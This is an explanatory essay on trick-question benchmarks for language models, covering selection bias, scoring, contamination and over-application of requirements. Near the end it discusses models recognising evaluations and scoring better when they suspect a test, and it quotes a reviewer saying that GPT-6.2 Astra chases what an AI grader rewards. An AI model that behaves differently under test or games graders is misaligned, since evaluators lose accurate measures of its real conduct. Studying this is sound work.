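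Li and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from their matched pairs. They tested four models with each of three instructions, which were to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal, and to break the goal down into steps and resources. They measured selectivity, the difference between how often a model applies a requirement when it holds and when it doesn't. Of the 12 combinations, only asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal reliably improved selectivity, and the gain was 0.04. Six of the 12 estimated changes were slightly negative.

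The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. SaliTrap contains only impossible tasks, so it can show whether an instruction helps a model find real flaws, but not whether the model also starts to find flaws in sound tasks. Li and colleagues could measure this second effect, which is called over-application. With GPT-5.4, the instruction to list conditions hardly changed how often the model respected real requirements, but it raised over-application by about 5 percentage points. A fourth instruction, which they analysed separately, was to imagine that the most conspicuous thing or place was unavailable. With DeepSeek R1, this raised over-application by 31 points and cut selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, while success on questions with a real requirement stayed the same.

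The models' initial performance also differed greatly. Without any added instruction, the four models in Li and colleagues' experiment already respected between 87 and 100 per cent of the real requirements, so they had little room to improve there, while the two models in the SaliTrap experiment had a great deal. The instructions were also worded differently, since none of Li and colleagues' three main instructions suggested that the task might be impossible or told the model to stop.

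An overall score can hide how an instruction affects questions with a hidden requirement, even when the test also includes questions without one. On Li and colleagues' earlier set of 500 prompts, an instruction to list conditions raised the share that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly all ten times from 51 to 58 per cent. On the questions with a hidden requirement, however, the share fell from 67 to 57 per cent. The overall improvement came from the versions without the requirement, which a judging model scored less reliably.

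The instruction to check requirements raised GLM-5.1's detection of impossible tasks by 31 points. It would improve selectivity only if it raised false objections to sound tasks by less than that. Whether it would help users overall depends on how common impossible tasks are. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are impossible, then at SaliTrap's rates the instruction would catch about 31 more of them. If it also led the model to reject 1% of sound requests, the model would wrongly reject 99. Nobody knows the real rate of false objections, but the researchers could estimate it by adding a workable version of each task, such as one in which the worker carries the sand in a bucket.

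### What a successful warning means

If a warning helps the model find more real catches without inventing others, that is evidence against ignorance as the cause of its earlier failures. The result doesn't favour either of the other explanations. As with the word "brainteaser", the warning may have stopped the model from assuming that the question was sensible, or it may just have made the model attend more closely to what the task needs.

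To separate them, a tester has to vary independently whether the user seems sincere and whether the user asks the model to check the plan. The table gives the expected answers from a model that says "walk" when asked the question on its own.

| Added to the car wash question | If the model had assumed that the question was sensible | If the distance had overridden the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a brainteaser." | Drive | Drive, if the word prompts a closer look |
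| "I'm leaving now. Check that I'll have everything I need." | Mostly walk | Drive |
| "I'm leaving now and really want to know." | Walk | Walk |

The second row matters most because its prompt includes a request for a check but no reason to suspect a trick. The tester should allow free-form answers, which can include the model's assumption about where the car is. Each version also needs a control version in which the user is only buying a gift card, to detect whether the model has just become more likely to answer "drive".

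Existing results come close to the second row and mostly support the explanation that the distance overrides the requirement. Jo's four-step instruction doesn't suggest a trick, yet it corrected most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers. In the SaliTrap experiment, the instruction to check requirements worked better on both models than the warning about a hidden impossible premise. But the checking instruction was also more explicit about stopping, which could account for some of its advantage.

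Claude Opus 4.6 is a possible exception. In cases where it had noticed a problem but complied anyway, a hint that the task might be impossible corrected 60 per cent, while a message saying that the question was a deliberate trap corrected 95 per cent. This difference would be expected if the model had complied because it interpreted the request as sincere. But the message about the trap also stated that one premise was definitely impossible and told the model not to attempt the task. Either of those could have produced the difference without changing how the model saw the user.

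## How trick-question tests are selected and scored, and what a pass shows

SaliTrap's scores are low partly because its makers kept only tasks that a strong model had already failed. Many other tests use questions selected in a similar way, so their failure rates don't estimate how often models go wrong in everyday use. High scores can also mislead, because a model may pass for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure.

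### Questions chosen because models fail them

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. It has 544 prompts, more than half of them with images, and most people find them easy. One pairs a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026, *Humanity's First Exam*) began by collecting widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. They then wrote new questions and put each one to five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, four times per model. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

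Each question also had to meet three "virality criteria". Simplicity means the task and the mistake are easy to explain. Relatability means people can solve the task without expert knowledge. Shock Value means a failure looks absurd in a model that can do much harder things.

It makes sense for testers to drop questions that every model answers correctly, since these can't show which model is better, but dropping them changes what the error rate means. For example, a model that always answers 950 of 1,000 everyday questions correctly and gets each of the other 50 right half the time has an everyday error rate of 2.5 per cent. If a tester asks it every question four times and keeps only those it gets wrong at least once, about 47 questions remain, and the model's error rate on them is 50 per cent.

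The same procedure can create a gap between people and models. If people and a model each get 900 of 1,000 questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, about 90 questions will be answered correctly only by the people and another 90 only by the model. The model would get every question wrong on a test made from the first 90, although it did as well as the people on the full set. Humanity's First Exam selects questions that people get right and models get wrong. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly.

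Its rule about model failures is fairly mild, however. It required only one wrong answer in 20, and if all five models answered a question correctly 95 per cent of the time, there would still be a 64 per cent chance of at least one. Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier test of expert knowledge, was much stricter. According to an article from the University of Sydney (2026), it excluded any question that a leading model could answer at the time, which is why the first scores were so much lower than on other tests.

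Selection can also make comparisons between models unfair. If some questions were included only because a particular model got them wrong, that model is at a disadvantage. Another model may have just as many weaknesses, but the questions weren't chosen to expose them.

Shock Value adds its own bias, because the researchers excluded mistakes that didn't look absurd. A model that often gets the notice period in a tenancy agreement slightly wrong may do real harm, but the mistake wouldn't amuse anyone on social media. The test's results therefore can't show that absurd mistakes are typical of models.

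The computer scientist Hector Levesque had earlier proposed a different aim, to ask questions that a program couldn't answer with shortcuts. One of his examples was whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A person thinks of the crocodile's short legs and the height of the hedges. A program could answer "no" just because it found no record of a crocodile in a steeplechase. That answer happens to be right, but the same shortcut would give the wrong answer about a gazelle.

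Levesque used this idea in the Winograd schema challenge, which he published with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. Its questions come in pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A model that always picks the same noun gets one of the two questions wrong. Li and colleagues' matched pairs use the same principle, and both designs can include questions that no model has failed.

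The challenge was well designed, but it did not stay hard for long. By 2019, language models trained on similar questions were answering more than 90 per cent correctly. Test designers struggle to anticipate every shortcut that a system might learn from a very large body of text.

Writing hidden-requirement questions that sound natural is also difficult. Li and colleagues had raters score each text for naturalness from 1 to 5 and planned to require an average of at least 4. They lowered the minimum to 3 before testing any model, because a minimum of 4 would have excluded every scenario that met their other criteria. The questions with a requirement averaged 3.96 before editing, so raters found them fairly natural, but slightly staged wording could still help a model recognise a test.

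### From an answer to a score

Forced-choice questions like Li and colleagues' matched pairs are easy to score, since at least 99.3 per cent of each model's replies followed the required format. But the model sees the right answer among the options and can sometimes pick it by luck. Free answers avoid this and let the model object or ask a question, but they need a judge, which is usually another model.

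To test how much a grader's instructions matter, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 replies, whose chosen options they already knew, under two sets of instructions. The first set contained only the question, the correct answer and the reply, and the grader was right about all 480. The second also described the hidden requirement, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle, even for versions of the question in which the requirement didn't apply.

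With the fuller instructions, the grader was still right about all 360 replies to the other versions, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct replies to the requirement-free versions as wrong. Those versions had 120 replies in total, so the models' accuracy on them would have appeared as less than 1 per cent instead of 80 per cent. Anyone relying on these grades would have concluded that the models almost always apply requirements that aren't there, although most of the replies marked wrong were correct.

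The grader's mistake resembles the ones that trick questions provoke. People given grading instructions normally assume that everything in them is relevant, as Grice's cooperative principle suggests. The grader's instructions included the fact that a drive-through requires a vehicle, and the grader may have treated that fact as settling the case it was grading. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their remedy doesn't depend on it. They recommend reading the choice automatically or writing separate grading instructions for each version.

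The same problem may have affected Li and colleagues' set of 500 prompts, where the grading model always saw the requirement. The people who checked its grades agreed with 75 to 87 per cent of them when the requirement had been removed, and with 89 to 97 per cent otherwise.

A tester who asks a question several times must also decide how to combine the answers. The average shows how often the model is right. A stricter rule that gives credit only if every answer is right can make the same model look far worse. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time will get ten out of ten only about 35 per cent of the time.

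Li and colleagues prefer the average, because the stricter rule mixes reasoning with how much the model's answers vary from run to run. Kelly and colleagues prefer the stricter rule, because a business can't automate a task if the model occasionally gets it wrong for no apparent reason. Both preferences are reasonable, since the two groups want to know different things. If a model gives nine correct answers with the right reason and one wrong answer, that is still good evidence that it understands a car has to be at the car wash, but the wrong answer matters a great deal when deciding whether to let the model run errands unsupervised.

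### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench shows how quickly a gap between people and models can close. It has 213 six-option multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. A model's score is its average over five runs. People tested by the project averaged 83.7 per cent.

| When | Best model on SimpleBench | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7 |
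| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from an earlier copy of the SimpleBench project's own page. The June figure also appears in a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, which lists the next best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 79.6. The September figure comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard, which also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 per cent. Tabbit marks its copy as unverified, but by November 2026 the project had crossed out the claim on its own page that people outperformed every tested model, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models".

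The human average is too uncertain to show exactly when models overtook people. Only nine people took part, all native English speakers with at least school mathematics, and each answered 25 questions. Treating their 225 answers as independent gives a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way, which is more than the 2.9 points by which Claude Fable 5.1 exceeded the human average. The true margin is wider, because answers from the same person tend to be correlated. The scores do show that the best models now do about as well on these questions as ordinary people, whereas the best models two years earlier got fewer than half right.

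One of the older scores, GPT-4o mini's 10.7 per cent, is well below the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing among six options. Over more than a thousand answers, that gap is too large to be bad luck, so something in the questions was drawing the model towards particular wrong options. Children in Piaget's experiment with counters also did much worse than they would have by guessing.

Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* quotes the standard prompt as telling the model "you always pick the most realistic answer". This discourages a model from treating a question about people and objects as a school exercise, though it doesn't warn of tricks. Models still did badly in 2024 with that instruction. The project also wrote a special prompt to get better results from selected models, but their results improved only slightly. If the models had mainly misunderstood what the testers wanted, a better explanation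 should have helped more. This is evidence against the objection that the test measures the reading of user intent, but only for those models and prompts.

### Right every time

Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure reliability. They turned each original question into a family of four by adding three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Faisal reports that a model gets credit for a family only when all 16 answers are right, four to each prompt. The researchers sampled each prompt six times, without a system prompt or web search.

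The top five of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on single tries. They averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure, from 80.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent, and the weakest model scored 18.6 per cent.

The drop is smaller than one might expect. If a model is right with probability p on each try and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all 16 answers right is

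p¹⁶

GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy was 97.8 per cent. If its mistakes were independent, it would have scored about 70 per cent (0.978¹⁶). It actually scored 92.4 per cent, so its mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. If they all fell in the 7.6 per cent of families it failed, it answered roughly 29 per cent of the prompts in those families wrongly.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy can fail most tasks with many steps. If mistakes are independent, a model that is right 96 per cent of the time will fail more than half of 17-step tasks, and one that is right 98 per cent of the time will fail more than half of 35-step tasks. But if the mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of problem, the model will complete many long tasks and repeatedly fail the ones that include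 something it finds hard. Those failures are easier to anticipate if someone has identified what the model finds hard.

The researchers also report a more generous measure, on which a model needs to succeed only once in four attempts. The top five models all scored 100 per cent. This suggests that they could do every kind of task in the test but didn't do so consistently, which would be a failure of performance rather than competence. The evidence is weaker where the answer is easy to guess, because a model that can't count the mugs but guesses among four plausible numbers has a 68 per cent chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

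People might not do well under the strict rule either. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, less than the best models. At that rate, 16 independent answers would all be right only about 21 per cent of the time. A careful person's mistakes are probably not independent, so the real figure could be much higher, but measuring it would require testing the same people repeatedly.

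The test's content is a more serious limitation for the dispute over trick questions. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions, made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. A model that miscounts mugs hasn't misread what the user wants, and it may not lack any knowledge about mugs. Only four of the 136 families are in the commonsense and physical reasoning category, so the overall score is very weak evidence of how a model would handle the car wash question.

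Another limitation is that the variations keep the logic of the question the same, whereas Li and colleagues changed the fact that decides the answer. Four versions of the car wash question with different distances and cars would all have the answer "drive", so a model that recommended driving for every errand would get full credit for reliability.

### Answers that models have already seen

When a question goes viral, people post the answer along with it, and developers may later train models on those posts. The presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data is called contamination. A contaminated model can answer "drive" to the car wash question because it has seen the right answer. Danilevsky suspected that this had happened within weeks.

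Adding a version in which the user only wants a gift card from the car wash gives some protection against contamination. A model that has memorised "car wash, so drive" will do better on the original question and worse on the gift card version, so its selectivity won't change. Li and colleagues therefore say that contamination may have raised their models' scores on questions with a requirement, but that scoring in pairs partly corrects for it. The correction would fail if people had posted both versions with their answers.

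Many of the posts explain why the car has to be at the car wash, and a model could learn something general from that explanation, as a person might, so seeing the answer isn't always cheating. A tester can check whether a model has learned this by asking about other things that must be present. In July 2026, five months after the car wash question spread, ten models were asked whether to walk or drive across the street for new tyres, and on average they still answered wrong more often than right. Anything they had learned from the viral question did not carry over reliably to this very similar one, though some may have finished their main training before the viral question appeared.

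Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 prompts private to guard against contamination. This prevents developers from training on those questions, but not on similar ones. The University of Sydney article makes this criticism of Humanity's Last Exam, attributing rising scores to models getting better at that exam's kind of question. Such practice can still be worthwhile, because a model taught to count objects in thousands of new pictures gets better at counting, even if the developer's aim was a higher leaderboard score.

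Google is also running a public competition until 15 December 2026 for everyday questions that current models get wrong, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes. New questions will keep the test from becoming too easy. But each round again selects questions because models fail them, so a lower score on a later version wouldn't mean that models had become worse.

### Instructions to be suspicious

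Developers can also improve a model's answers by telling it to be careful with puzzles. Anthropic did this in its published 2025 system prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat apps. When a user presented a classic puzzle, Claude was to quote every condition word for word before solving it, to check that the puzzle wasn't a new variant.

The instruction to check the wording is aimed at altered puzzles, such as the one in which the surgeon is the boy's father. It is useful whether the user is setting a trap or has miscopied the puzzle. It does not give the answer, so Claude must still work with the changed condition to answer correctly. But the instruction applies only when Claude recognises a classic puzzle, and the car wash question was not one in February 2026.

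A model might do well in the chat app because of an instruction in the system prompt that is absent elsewhere. Li and colleagues' tests, for example, left the system prompt empty. If the app's answer changes from one month to the next, the cause may be a new sentence in the app's system prompt rather than a better model.

Models can over-apply broader suspicion. DeepSeek R1 did so much more when it was instructed to imagine that something was unavailable. An instruction that affects only famous puzzles, such as the one about the wolf, goat and cabbage, is safer because people rarely ask about them for practical reasons.

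### Recognising a test

A model may also become suspicious without any such instruction, because many trick questions look like quiz questions. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models whether prompts and conversations came from tests or from real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the first as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

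A model can pass a two-option test just by recognising that it is a test. If it suspects a trick, it can reason that the tempting answer must be wrong and choose the other, without knowing anything about car washes. With six options, it would still have to find the right one, and in a free answer it would have to explain the catch. The answer "drive" with the explanation that the car has to be at the car wash is therefore much better evidence of understanding than the word alone.

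More often, recognizing a trick question probably makes a model check it more carefully. A correct answer then shows that the model has the relevant knowledge, but not that it would use that knowledge when a sincere user asks.

- c is the model's accuracy when it suspects a test.
- o is its accuracy when it does not.
- t is how often it suspects a test when it is taking one.
- u is how often it suspects a test in ordinary use.

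Its test score is tc + (1 − t)o, and its accuracy in ordinary use is uc + (1 − u)o. If the questions are otherwise equally hard, the test overstates its ordinary accuracy by

(t − u)(c − o)

To use invented numbers, a model might be right 95 per cent of the time when it classifies a conversation as a test and 60 per cent of the time when it does not. If it classifies 5 per cent of ordinary conversations as tests, its accuracy in ordinary conversations is about 62 per cent. If it also classifies 20 per cent of actual tests as tests, it scores 67 per cent on them, which is fairly close to its ordinary accuracy. If a later version raises that 20 per cent to 90 per cent and is otherwise identical, it scores 91.5 per cent on tests, but its accuracy in ordinary conversations is still about 62 per cent.

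Developers could close the gap between test and everyday performance by having the model check every question as carefully as it checks a test. That would raise accuracy on real questions with a catch, but it might also lead the model to find catches that aren't there. A tester can measure the gap by comparing scores on bare questions with scores on the same questions inside realistic messages, though the longer messages also contain more for the model to process.

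A model that recognises a question as a test has correctly judged what the asker wants. If trick questions test how well models judge user intent, as Danilevsky thinks, the model deserves to pass. But being good at recognising testers is little help with a user who has described a practical problem badly.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads Humanity's First Exam, may be an example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the model has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants it to do. He adds that it seems very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user intended. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback on the model has also been negative. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of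 the research group Epoch AI. Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead Epoch's index of general capability, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.
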